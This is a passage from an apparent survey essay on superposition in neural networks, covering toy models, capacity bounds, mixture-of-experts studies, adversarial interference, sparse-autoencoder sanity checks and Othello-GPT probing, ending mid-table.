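The smallest case, with two features, one dimension and no bias, shows where the trade-off comes from. The network can give the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, which stores the first perfectly and drops the second. Or it can use weights of 1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂ and the two readings are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Dropping the second feature causes no error when the feature is inactive. When it is active, the error equals its value, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average squared error is 1/3. The feature is active with probability p, so the expected squared error is p/3.

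Sharing produces no error unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². If both are active and x₁ is larger, the first reading is x₁ − x₂ and the second is 0, so both are too low by x₂. In either order, each error equals the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6. The expected squared error, summed over both features, is therefore p²/3. If the features are equally important, this is p times the expected squared error from dropping one of them. For example, if each feature is active on a tenth of inputs, sharing produces a tenth as much squared error as dropping.

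Now let the second feature have importance I while the first keeps importance 1. Sharing costs (1 + I)p²/6 and dropping the second feature costs Ip/3, so sharing wins when

p < 2I/(1 + I).

This holds for I up to 1. If the second feature is more important, the alternative to sharing is to drop the first, which gives a loss of p/3. Sharing gives a lower loss when p < 2/(1 + I).

The numbers depend on the assumed distribution. Shi and colleagues work the same example with features that always equal 1 when active. Two active features then cancel completely, so the expected loss is 2p² if the features share a dimension and p if one is dropped. At equal importance, the threshold is therefore 1/2 instead of 1.

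### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size while varying I from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01. They plotted what happened to the second feature at each combination, averaging over ten networks after discarding the one with the highest loss. The plot has three regions, and the two inequalities explain their layout. The boundary of the sharing region is at p ≈ 0.18 when I is 0.1, rises to 1 when the features are equally important, and falls back to 0.18 when I is 10. The network stores both features below the boundary and gives the whole dimension to the more important one above it.

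*Toy Models of Superposition* calls the boundary a phase change, by analogy with freezing or boiling. The losses of two strategies cross there, so the best weights jump straight from (1, 0) to (1, −1).

That sharpness comes partly from comparing only a few fixed candidate solutions. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature loss exactly for networks without a bias. The best weights sometimes change smoothly as the features become rarer, which explains a blurred patch in the diagram of trained networks. McGrath also found a solution missing from the original comparison, in which both weights are about 1/√2 and the network outputs the average of the two features as its estimate of each.

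| Weights | Strategy | Cost at equal importance, no bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | Store one feature, drop the other | p/3 |
| 1 and −1 | Store both in opposite directions | p²/3 |
| 1/√2 and 1/√2 | Output the average for both | p/3 − p²/4 |

When the features are equally important, the third strategy has a lower loss than the second once p exceeds 4/7, so opposite directions stop being the best choice well before p reaches 1. The simple inequality gives the right answer for rare features, which are the ones superposition is supposed to be about, but the wrong answer for common features of similar importance. Researchers at Redwood Research reproduced the diagram and reported that it looks quite different with activation functions other than ReLU.

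### Fractions of a dimension

With more features and dimensions, sharing takes many forms. Elhage and colleagues measure it by a feature's *dimensionality*:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and a feature the network drops has a dimensionality of 0. In a triangle of three unit vectors, each feature has a dot product of −1/2 with each of the other two, so its dimensionality is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

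In the main experiment, the network had 30 dimensions for 400 equally important features. As the researchers varied how rare the features were, the features' dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions rather than spreading evenly between 0 and 1. Each fraction corresponds to a geometric shape.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions used | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
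| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube-like solid with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Pairing features in opposite directions was the best arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. The shapes that features form resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of finding how electric charges that repel one another settle on a sphere. Large networks split their space into perpendicular parts, each containing one small shape, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its own shape.

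The fractions are less remarkable than they look, because simple division gives them once a group of features shares its dimensions equally. It is more surprising that training produced these small, regular groups, which nobody had predicted. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was partly peculiar to their model. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) gives some support to this suspicion. It analyses a similar network with a quadratic activation function, in which features share dimensions only when a little more capacity for any of them would bring the same benefit. According to Shi and colleagues, that network tends to put its shared features in one large block, whereas the ReLU network forms small shapes.

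### Larger networks and correlated features

The small shapes appear when only a few features are active at once. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studied the same model with 10,000 equally important features, an average of 50 of them active per input. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished them. Some had directions of substantial length, while the directions of the rest shrank almost to zero. The first group grew with the width of the network until it included every feature.

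They explain this transition by comparing two costs. Leaving a feature out costs the same at any width. Storing it costs less in a wider network, because the directions overlap less. The two are comparable at a width of about

E log(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features. With 10,000 features and 50 active, this is about 265, multiplied by a constant that the formula leaves open. The trained networks followed the predicted scaling. Above the critical width, the loss falls in proportion to 1/m and grows roughly with the square of E. Below it, the loss depends only weakly on width. Unlike the jump in the two-feature network, this transition is continuous, since the share of stored features rises smoothly to 1. When some features are active more often than others, the frequent ones take up more space and the transition comes at a larger width.

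All these features were statistically independent, unlike the features of real text. Elhage and colleagues had tested small sets of correlated features and found that networks store them at right angles if there is room, side by side if there is less, and merged into one direction if there is less still. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic correlations. Its network had the same design as the original, and each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of text.

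In this setting interference can help. A passage that contains "December" is more likely than most to contain "Christmas", so when "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", the change is often in the right direction. The network placed related words close together, and the months formed a circle. The clusters were clear in a narrow network and faded in a wider one, but they came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They attribute the penalty's effect to the size of the weights each solution needs. Filtering out interference takes a direction of about length 1 for every feature, so the total squared weight is about the number of features. A network that relies on correlations can work with a total close to its width, which is much smaller. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) also found that weight decay changes how much superposition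 a toy network has.

The 2022 model therefore predicts the wrong geometry for correlated data unless the correlations are added to its assumptions. With that correction, features are still stored in superposition, but they are not arranged as far apart as possible.

### Reading the features back

The mathematics of storing a sparse list in a shorter one is older than interpretability. *Sparse coding*, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied to natural images in 1996, describes each image as a sum of a few elements from a large learned dictionary. *Compressed sensing*, developed in the mid-2000s, shows how to recover a sparse list of numbers from far fewer measurements than the list has entries. Elhage and colleagues say both are closely related to their model. Their contribution was to show that ordinary training can produce such a code in a neural network.

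A compressed-sensing algorithm can search through possible inputs for a sparse one that fits the measurements, but the next layer of a network has to read the stored values with one weighted sum and one nonlinearity. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how much this restriction matters when at most k of N features are active at once. A compressed-sensing algorithm needs a width of about k log(N/k). A linear readout can work at a width of about k² log N, but not at one much smaller. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 50 active features need a width of the order of 50 with compressed sensing and 2,500 with a linear readout.

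The square comes from adding up interference. Reading a feature can pick up an error from each of the k active features, so keeping every overlap below ε/k is enough to keep the total error below ε. Fitting N directions that close to perpendicular takes a width of about (k/ε)² log N. The harder part of the proof shows that the width must grow nearly quadratically with k for any choice of directions. Each feature's direction has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions used to read the other features, but the feature directions can overlap one another heavily.

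Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and an activation function to the linear readout hardly helps. This is compatible with the toy model, where the ReLU made superposition possible, because they require accurate readings for every allowed combination of features. The toy network's loss is an average, so it can do well while failing on the rare inputs where two opposite features are both active. Shi and colleagues show that in the two-feature example, as the features become rarer, the ReLU readout comes to account for nearly all the variation in each, while the best linear readout never accounts for more than half. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that the layer stores.

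A layer can store exponentially many features, as is often said, if the number active at once stays fixed as features are added. But if every added feature is active with the same probability p, the number active grows too. A bound in the appendix to the 2022 paper then requires a width of order np log(1/p), so the number of features can grow only in proportion to the width. Since E = np, this bound has the same expression that Guo and colleagues found for their transition.

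### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, which takes more neurons than storing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied layers that take in many yes-or-no features and compute M new ones, each true when both inputs in a particular pair are true. A layer can store the M results in as few as about log M neurons, but it needs at least about √(M log M) to compute them. For a million new features, ignoring constants, that is roughly 20 neurons for storage and 4,500 for computation.

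They reach the second figure by counting. There are M! ways to order M different outputs, and a design that can be set up to compute any of them needs about M log M bits of adjustable parameters to specify which one. A layer of n neurons connected to another n has n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least about √(M log M). Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit. But as Shi and colleagues stress, the limit applies to a design that must be able to do every task in the family. A network specialised for one task may need fewer neurons.

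Whether training finds such solutions is a separate question. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature and so handles only 20 features, but when the features were sparse, the network shared neurons between them and handled more. *Compressed Computation* (2025) objects that the computation in such toy tasks is largely trivial, and that it is hard to use them to distinguish real computation in superposition from other kinds of compression.

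Shi and colleagues review a later dispute that shows why the distinction matters. A 2025 experiment trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and the network did better than one that handled 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. A follow-up traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of features in the training target, and the advantage disappeared without the mixing. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), the outcome depended on the loss. With squared error, the network again handled half the features and ignored the others. With errors raised to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors much more heavily, it spread each feature over five to seven neurons and handled all 100. Sparse features and a shortage of neurons were not enough to produce computation in superposition on this task.

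### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

The basic toy model is of little use for studying polysemantic neurons, because its middle layer has no activation function. Rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change the output, so the individual entries of h have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU in the middle layer. As features became rarer, neurons that had each represented one feature began to respond to several.

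Superposition is thus only one way to get polysemantic neurons. Rotating perpendicular feature directions can also produce them, as in the earlier 45-degree example. In a 2024 study, Shi and colleagues describe another way, which occurs in networks with capacity to spare. The random starting weights happened to favour the same neuron for two or more features, and training under noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity then kept those features on that neuron.

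The neuron may instead be responding to one thing that researchers have counted as two. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, considered neurons that respond to "bank" both as a lender and as a riverside. Standard measures count this as two concepts compressed into one neuron, but the neuron may just be responding to the word. In language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, they found more overlap between different meanings of one word than between different words with the same meaning.

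Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence for superposition. Using a stated method to recover more features from a layer than the layer has dimensions would be stronger evidence.

### The toy model and the four marks

Within the toy model's own setting, a few assumptions about sparsity, importance and the loss are enough to derive when features share a dimension and how wide a layer must be to hold them all. Other activation functions and correlated data require more assumptions, and the geometry changes each time. The model also makes quantitative predictions that have held in trained networks, such as the boundary for rare features and the critical width. Researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results.

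It passed one test that it could have failed. Elhage and colleagues wrote that if networks could not represent more features than they have neurons, "the superposition hypothesis may be comfortably dismissed", and experience with linear models suggested that they could not. But the test was only whether superposition is possible, so one favourable network was enough to pass it. The fourth mark cannot be met, because the researchers defined the features and directions at the start, which leaves none to discover later.

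The toy model's success does not carry over to other networks, because its designers supplied the conditions that superposition needs. They made the features separate, sparse numbers, provided more of them than there were dimensions, and rewarded the network for reconstructing every one. A language model is trained to predict the next token, and it is unknown whether its internal features form a list of this kind. Like Huxley's early calculations with carrier molecules, the toy model shows that certain ingredients are enough to produce an effect, but other ingredients might produce it too. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to occur in real networks but were much less sure about the geometry, where they found it "very unclear what to generalize". Evidence about other networks has to come from features that nobody built in, and from a prediction that would fail if those networks'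 polysemantic neurons had one of the other causes.

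## Predictions of superposition tested on other networks

Researchers can test some consequences of superposition without a list of a network's features. The overlap between feature directions should affect how much extra width improves a network, how the network stores features when only part of it runs at a time, and which small changes to an input cause it to make errors. Elhage and colleagues predicted the second of these effects in 2022, before anyone had measured it. The other two predictions concern phenomena that researchers had already observed and explained in other ways.

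### Loss and width

A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next token. Researchers have known since 2020 that loss falls roughly as a power of model size. This relationship is called a *neural scaling law*, and researchers disagree about its cause. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* attributes the effect of model width on loss to superposition. Its argument uses the toy model described earlier, with features that occur at different frequencies.

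When only feature j is active, with value 1, the reading for any other feature i should be 0, but it includes the overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ, which adds about (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² to the squared error. In a layer of width m, a direction of length 1 has components along m perpendicular axes, and the squares of these components add up to 1. If one of the axes is another direction of length 1, the component along it is the overlap between the two directions. If the first direction is equally likely to point anywhere, every component has the same average square, so the average squared overlap is 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halves the interference.

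When there are many directions, placing them more carefully hardly reduces their overlap. No arrangement of 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions can keep every squared overlap below 0.00098, and the average for random directions is only slightly higher, at 0.001.

This argument applies to *strong superposition*, in which the layer stores every feature and accepts the overlap. In *weak superposition*, the layer stores only the most common features, with little or no overlap, and drops the rest. Its loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−α, with α above 1, and the layer stores the first m features, the loss is proportional to

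m^−(α−1)

For α = 1.2, doubling the width would reduce this loss by 13%, compared with 50% under strong superposition.

Toy networks followed both laws. The researchers controlled the amount of superposition by changing the weight decay. Under strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for several frequency distributions. When the frequencies were very uneven, with α above about 1.5, the loss fell faster, with an exponent close to 2(α−1). The researchers observed this exponent but could not fully derive it.

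They then turned to four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. For its direction they took the corresponding row of the *output head*, the matrix that turns the final activation vector into a score for every token. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. They fitted the loss with

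L = C/m^β + L₀

where C is a constant and L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on model size, including the unpredictability of language itself. The fitted exponent β was 0.91 ± 0.04. They also inferred a value for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling. In those models, the loss that depends on size falls as the number of parameters to the power 0.35, and the number of parameters grows as the width to the power 2.52. Multiplying the exponents gives 0.88 ± 0.06. Both values are close to 1, but each is about two margins of error below it.

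The result is a retrodiction, since the scaling laws were already public, but it still counts against weak superposition. The frequency of the i-th most common token falls roughly as 1/i, so a model that stored only the most common tokens would have an exponent near 0. The result does not rule out other theories that give an exponent of 1. In one of them, parts of the network make independent noisy estimates of the same quantity, and averaging m such estimates reduces the squared error as 1/m. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* argues that this theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need, and large language models may not be such networks.

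The overlaps in the output head are weaker evidence than they appear. With 50,000 tokens in a few thousand dimensions, some overlap is inevitable, and random directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The researchers did not measure the middle layers, where a model would have to store features more abstract than tokens. The larger models in these families are also deeper as well as wider, so to explain the total loss, the researchers have to assume that the part due to limited depth falls at a similar rate.

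An experiment that changed the amount of superposition directly would be more informative. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics. The scaling paper predicts that training methods that encourage superposition will let smaller models match larger ones. It cites nGPT, a design that keeps the rows of its weight matrices at length 1 and trains faster than usual. But nGPT also fixes the length of its activation vectors, so its faster training may have another cause.

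Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, extended the idea from width to training time. In their toy model, a student network learns to copy a teacher that multiplies each of 1,024 features by a fixed number. The frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to i^−a, and the teacher's multiplier for it is i^−b. Without superposition, the student learns each feature separately. The error on a feature shrinks at a rate proportional to its frequency, so rare features take much longer. The loss then falls with training time t as

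t^−(a + 2b − 1)/a

With a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent is about 0.09. When the student passed its features through a narrower layer, the exponent was about 1 for every combination of a and b they tried. They attribute this to the narrow layer mixing common and rare features, so that the student learns them all at similar speeds.

They observed this exponent but did not derive it. The student with the narrow layer also had a bias and a ReLU, which the other student lacked, so width was not the only difference between them. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet established a comparable speed-up in trained language models.

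### Mixture-of-experts models

A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces some of its layers with sets of smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a router chooses only a few experts to run. This is now the most common design for very large language models because it saves computation.

Elhage and colleagues argued that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition. An ordinary (*dense*) network computes every neuron on every input, so a neuron reserved for a rare feature uses computation even when the feature is absent. If a network computed only its active neurons, it could replace one shared neuron with several dedicated ones without extra computation, and the features would no longer interfere. Real mixture-of-experts models only approximate this ideal, since their routers switch whole experts on and off, and the argument gives no estimate of how large the reduction should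 be. The prediction is still a test of superposition, because if polysemantic neurons came from accidents of initialisation, there would be no obvious reason for a router to make them rarer.

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested the prediction in toy networks. Each expert was a small copy of the 2022 reconstruction network, and a router learned which experts to use. For data with 100 features, they compared a dense network of 20 dimensions with mixtures that divided 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network stored the most features per dimension. Mixtures with more experts stored fewer, partly because features stored in different experts cannot interfere with each other.

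The paper describes the mixtures as more "monosemantic", meaning that they have less superposition, not that each neuron responds to only one thing. The dense network also reconstructed its input more accurately than the mixtures at every level of sparsity, although the gap shrank with more experts. This fits the idea that superposition helps a network with limited space.

In mixture-of-experts networks with more than one expert, most changes in how the network stored a feature were gradual, unlike the sharp boundaries in the 2022 phase diagram. This was true even when the mixture used as many dimensions per input as the dense network. The experts also differed from one another, and one usually specialised in the most important feature. A mixture is therefore not just a collection of small dense networks, and the toy theory would need a new calculation to cover it.

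In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared 12 real language models, some mixture-of-experts and some dense. They tested 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, computer code and ordinary text, using linear probes that each read between 1 and 64 neurons. If a layer spreads a concept over many neurons, a probe that reads only one should do badly. In the mixture-of-experts models, the best single neuron often identified a concept almost perfectly, while the dense models needed more neurons. Single neurons also identified concepts better in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6% of its experts for each token, than in Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 25%. Total size does not seem to explain the difference between mixture-of-experts and dense models. OLMoE-1B-7B and the dense OLMo-7B both have about 7 billion parameters, and OLMoE did better while using only about 1 billion of them per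 token.

These results agree with the prediction, but the method favours mixture-of-experts models. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues report the best layer, and in a mixture they judge each layer by its best expert. OLMoE has 64 experts in each of 16 layers, so its score for a concept is the best of 1,024 candidates, while a dense model has only one candidate per layer. Even if the neurons in both models were equally mixed, the best of 1,024 would probably be better than the best of a few dozen.

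The probes for each expert also used only the tokens that the router had sent to it. Suppose a neuron responds to both closing brackets and French verbs, but the router never sends French to its expert. In the filtered data, the neuron seems to respond only to brackets. Herbst and colleagues filtered the tokens to measure how an expert represents what it receives, and they acknowledge that the router has already done some of the sorting. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but the filtering makes the comparison with dense models uneven.

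Filtering can inflate the scores in another way. The scores are F1 values, which combine the share of positive examples a probe finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct. A probe that labels every example positive scores 0.67 if half of the examples are positive, but 0.95 if 90% are. Unless researchers rebalance the data after filtering, an expert that receives mostly examples of a concept can get a high score without having a neuron for it. Using the best expert's score for the whole model makes it more likely that the score comes from such an expert.

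These probes measure how far a concept is concentrated in single neurons, not how much feature directions overlap. An expert could have clean neurons for all 58 concepts and still store thousands of others in superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues measured overlap only in toy networks, and Herbst and colleagues, who studied real models, did not measure it.

In a more selective 2026 experiment, which Shi and colleagues review, Kong and colleagues split neurons into a larger number of sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. The neurons became less polysemantic and accuracy improved, especially where many features had shared each neuron. Random splits worked nearly as well as planned ones. These results support the idea that crowding makes neurons polysemantic, but the experiment did not involve routing.

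The experts each tend to handle a mix of subjects. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested whether each expert handles a single subject. For each expert, they found the 20 sparse autoencoder directions that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted descriptions of all the directions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with one subject would have all 20 of its directions in one group, while 20 random directions would be spread over about 17. The average was 10.8 groups in OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. For example, one expert handled both C/C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

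Lasy and colleagues explain this partly by interference, which is low when an expert serves two subjects that rarely occur together. They also suggest a cause unrelated to superposition. Training usually rewards the router for using all experts equally, so when a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts.

Their finding makes it less likely that expert neurons look clean only because each expert sees one kind of text. It also shows how flexible superposition is as an explanation, since researchers use interference to explain both why features should be less mixed inside an expert and why an expert should handle a mixture of subjects. The 2022 prediction was risky because Elhage and colleagues specified one direction in advance, but testing it still requires measuring overlap in a large model.

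### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it, although a person would still classify it correctly. Researchers had known about adversarial examples for years before the toy model, and had variously attributed them to badly placed boundaries between classes, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and patterns in the training data that are useful for prediction but easy to disturb. Superposition therefore deserves little credit for predicting that adversarial examples exist, but it does imply something about which alterations should work.

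Sparsity normally keeps interference small, but an attacker can get around this by slightly activating many features whose interference adds up. If 1,000 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising all of them by 0.01 changes the target's reading by 1. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They computed the attacks directly from the network's weights.

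Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied which inputs an attack should change. Their synthetic network receives evidence for several classes and has to choose the class with the most. It must do this through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, so the class directions overlap. Let E be the matrix that maps the input into this layer, and let w₁ and w₂ be the directions along which the network reads the original class and the attacker's target. For an alteration of fixed size, the most effective one is proportional to

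Eᵀ(w₂ − w₁)

In the trained networks, each input's direction in the layer roughly matches the direction for its class. The best attack therefore changes each input in proportion to the overlap between its class direction and w₂ − w₁. It changes even inputs that are evidence for neither class. Changing those inputs would have no effect if the class directions were perpendicular.

To test the formula, they used a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that most increases the network's error. The resulting alterations closely matched the prediction. Their cosine similarity with it, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random alterations scored about 0. But the network is linear up to its class scores, so a method that follows the gradient is almost bound to find an answer close to the formula's,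 and the match mostly confirms the algebra.

Two other experiments are more informative. In one, the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, and the network learned perpendicular directions and all 1,000 attacks failed. The theory predicts this, although the added dimensions also gave the network more capacity.

The other experiment measured *transfer*, which is when an attack designed for one network also fools another. Networks with the same arrangement of directions should be vulnerable to the same attacks, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. When the inputs were uncorrelated, separately trained networks learned different arrangements and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data led the networks to similar arrangements, 98% transferred. The result does not completely separate superposition from explanations based on fragile patterns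 in the data, because those also predict transfer and the researchers changed the arrangement by changing the data.

Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the narrower this layer was, the more closely successful attacks followed the overlaps between class directions. But Shi and colleagues report that resistance to attack stayed low and roughly constant as the width changed. If interference in this layer were the main weakness, a wider layer should have made the classifier safer. The wider networks may still have had some interference, because weight decay can compress a representation even without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues reasonably conclude only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, and that networks can also be vulnerable without it.

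If interference were a major cause of vulnerability to attacks in ordinary networks, *adversarial training*, which teaches a network to resist attacks by training it on them, should reduce superposition. The evidence conflicts. Gorton and Lewis (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found the expected reduction in toy networks. In ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of fewer features. Bereska and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the number of features from how evenly activity was spread over an autoencoder's directions. If activity is spread equally over ten directions, for example, the estimate is ten. Adversarial training increased this estimate on simple tasks with plenty of capacity and decreased it on harder tasks or in smaller networks.

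Both methods estimate the number of features in a network indirectly, and their results depend on how well the autoencoder works. Reconstruction can also improve for reasons unrelated to the number of features.

### What sparse autoencoders can confirm

A dictionary with millions of interpretable directions is not direct evidence that a model stores millions of features. Researchers choose the dictionary's size before training it, so they decide in advance that it will have more directions than the layer has dimensions. The method also assumes that features are sparse and linear, and dictionaries trained from different random starting points share only some of their directions.

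*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether autoencoders can recover superposed features that are known to exist. The researchers generated 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the right dictionary size and level of sparsity. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance in the data but recovered almost none of the features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, which fixes the number of active directions per input, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in language, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

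Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. A language model may also store features that an autoencoder fails to find.

In a second experiment, they trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but restricted the training of part of each dictionary. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed at random values. In another, they could move only slightly from their random starting points. In a third, the weights that determine when each direction becomes active stayed random. The constrained dictionaries scored nearly as well as normal ones on common measures.

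| Measure | Normal dictionary | Constrained dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a description predicts a direction's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a named concept from one direction | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

High scores on these measures therefore do not show that training found the model's own features. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2021. The inputs that most strongly activated random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as those that most strongly activated trained neurons.

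But the constrained dictionaries were not entirely random, since training could still change the other parts of every version. In the version with slight movement, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a quite different, learned direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 would reflect a lot of learning. The editing test was also informative at only one of the three layers studied, because both kinds of dictionary scored about 0.5 at the other two.

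Trained dictionaries pass some stricter tests, which Shi and colleagues collect. In one, researchers used dictionaries to reconstruct the positions of chess pieces from the activations of a network trained on chess games. The best dictionaries scored 0.85, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries trained on a network with random weights and 0.98 for linear probes. In another, GPT-2 small had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Researchers changed a few dictionary directions to try to alter the answer in a specified way, and trained dictionaries did markedly better than dictionaries with random, fixed directions. These results show that dictionaries can capture information that a network has learned and uses, but not that the network stores more features than it has dimensions.

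Dictionaries also leave part of each activation vector unexplained, and this residue has structure. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues (2025) predicted the residue with a linear function of the original activation vector, which explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in an average coordinate, depending on the dictionary. A similar function explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the residue's squared length. Larger dictionaries tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

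Engels and colleagues also measured how the unexplained share of the variance in one layer of Gemma 2 9B changed with the number of directions D. They fitted it with

0.186 + 2.708/D^0.317

By this formula, increasing the dictionary from 16,000 to a million directions reduces the unexplained share from about 31% to 22%, and no dictionary of this kind would get it below 18.6%. The limit is an extrapolation and may not hold for much larger dictionaries. If it does hold, the remaining 18.6% might be a dense component that is not a sum of a few features, or curved features that single directions approximate badly. It might also come from faults in training, such as the tendency of some autoencoders to underestimate how active a feature is.

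This residue is compatible with superposition. Most of the autoencoders in the synthetic experiment left about 30% of the variance unexplained, even though the data consisted entirely of sparse, superposed features. Interpretability scores are also inconclusive, since a high score can occur without superposition.

Some of the most direct evidence from a trained language model comes from a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who used sparse probes rather than a dictionary to study compound words in the Pythia models. In the early layers, they found neurons that responded to a particular compound and also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, no single neuron was reliable, but the summed activations of three separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations they examined. One would expect this if several features shared the same neurons and the network could still tell them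 apart. As Shi and colleagues point out, the neurons might instead be detecting finer features that occur together only in that compound. Gurnee and colleagues also did not try to show that the layer had more features than neurons.

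## The Othello network and the case for linear representation

Superposition assumes that features have directions, and researchers often defend that assumption by pointing to a small network trained on the board game Othello. The network looked like a counterexample at first, but within a year it had become one of the best-known pieces of evidence for linear representation.

### Reading the board from a list of moves

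In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model had eight layers of width 512 and received only the sequence of squares played, with no board, colours or rules. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorisation could not explain this, because a network trained on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well.

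Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% for an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer had an error as low as 1.7% on the trained network but never below 25% on the untrained one, so it was not simply working out the board from the raw moves.

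Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used this information. They adjusted its activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe classified a chosen disc as the opposite colour, repeated this at each later layer, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the change. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. They concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

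### Mine and yours

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, found a different explanation by studying individual neurons. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron that responded on black's turns when there was a white disc on square D1 and a black disc on E2, and on white's turns when the colours were reversed. In both cases, the opponent has a disc on D1 and the player about to move has one on E2.

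In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) therefore trained linear probes with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" refers to the discs of the player about to move.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
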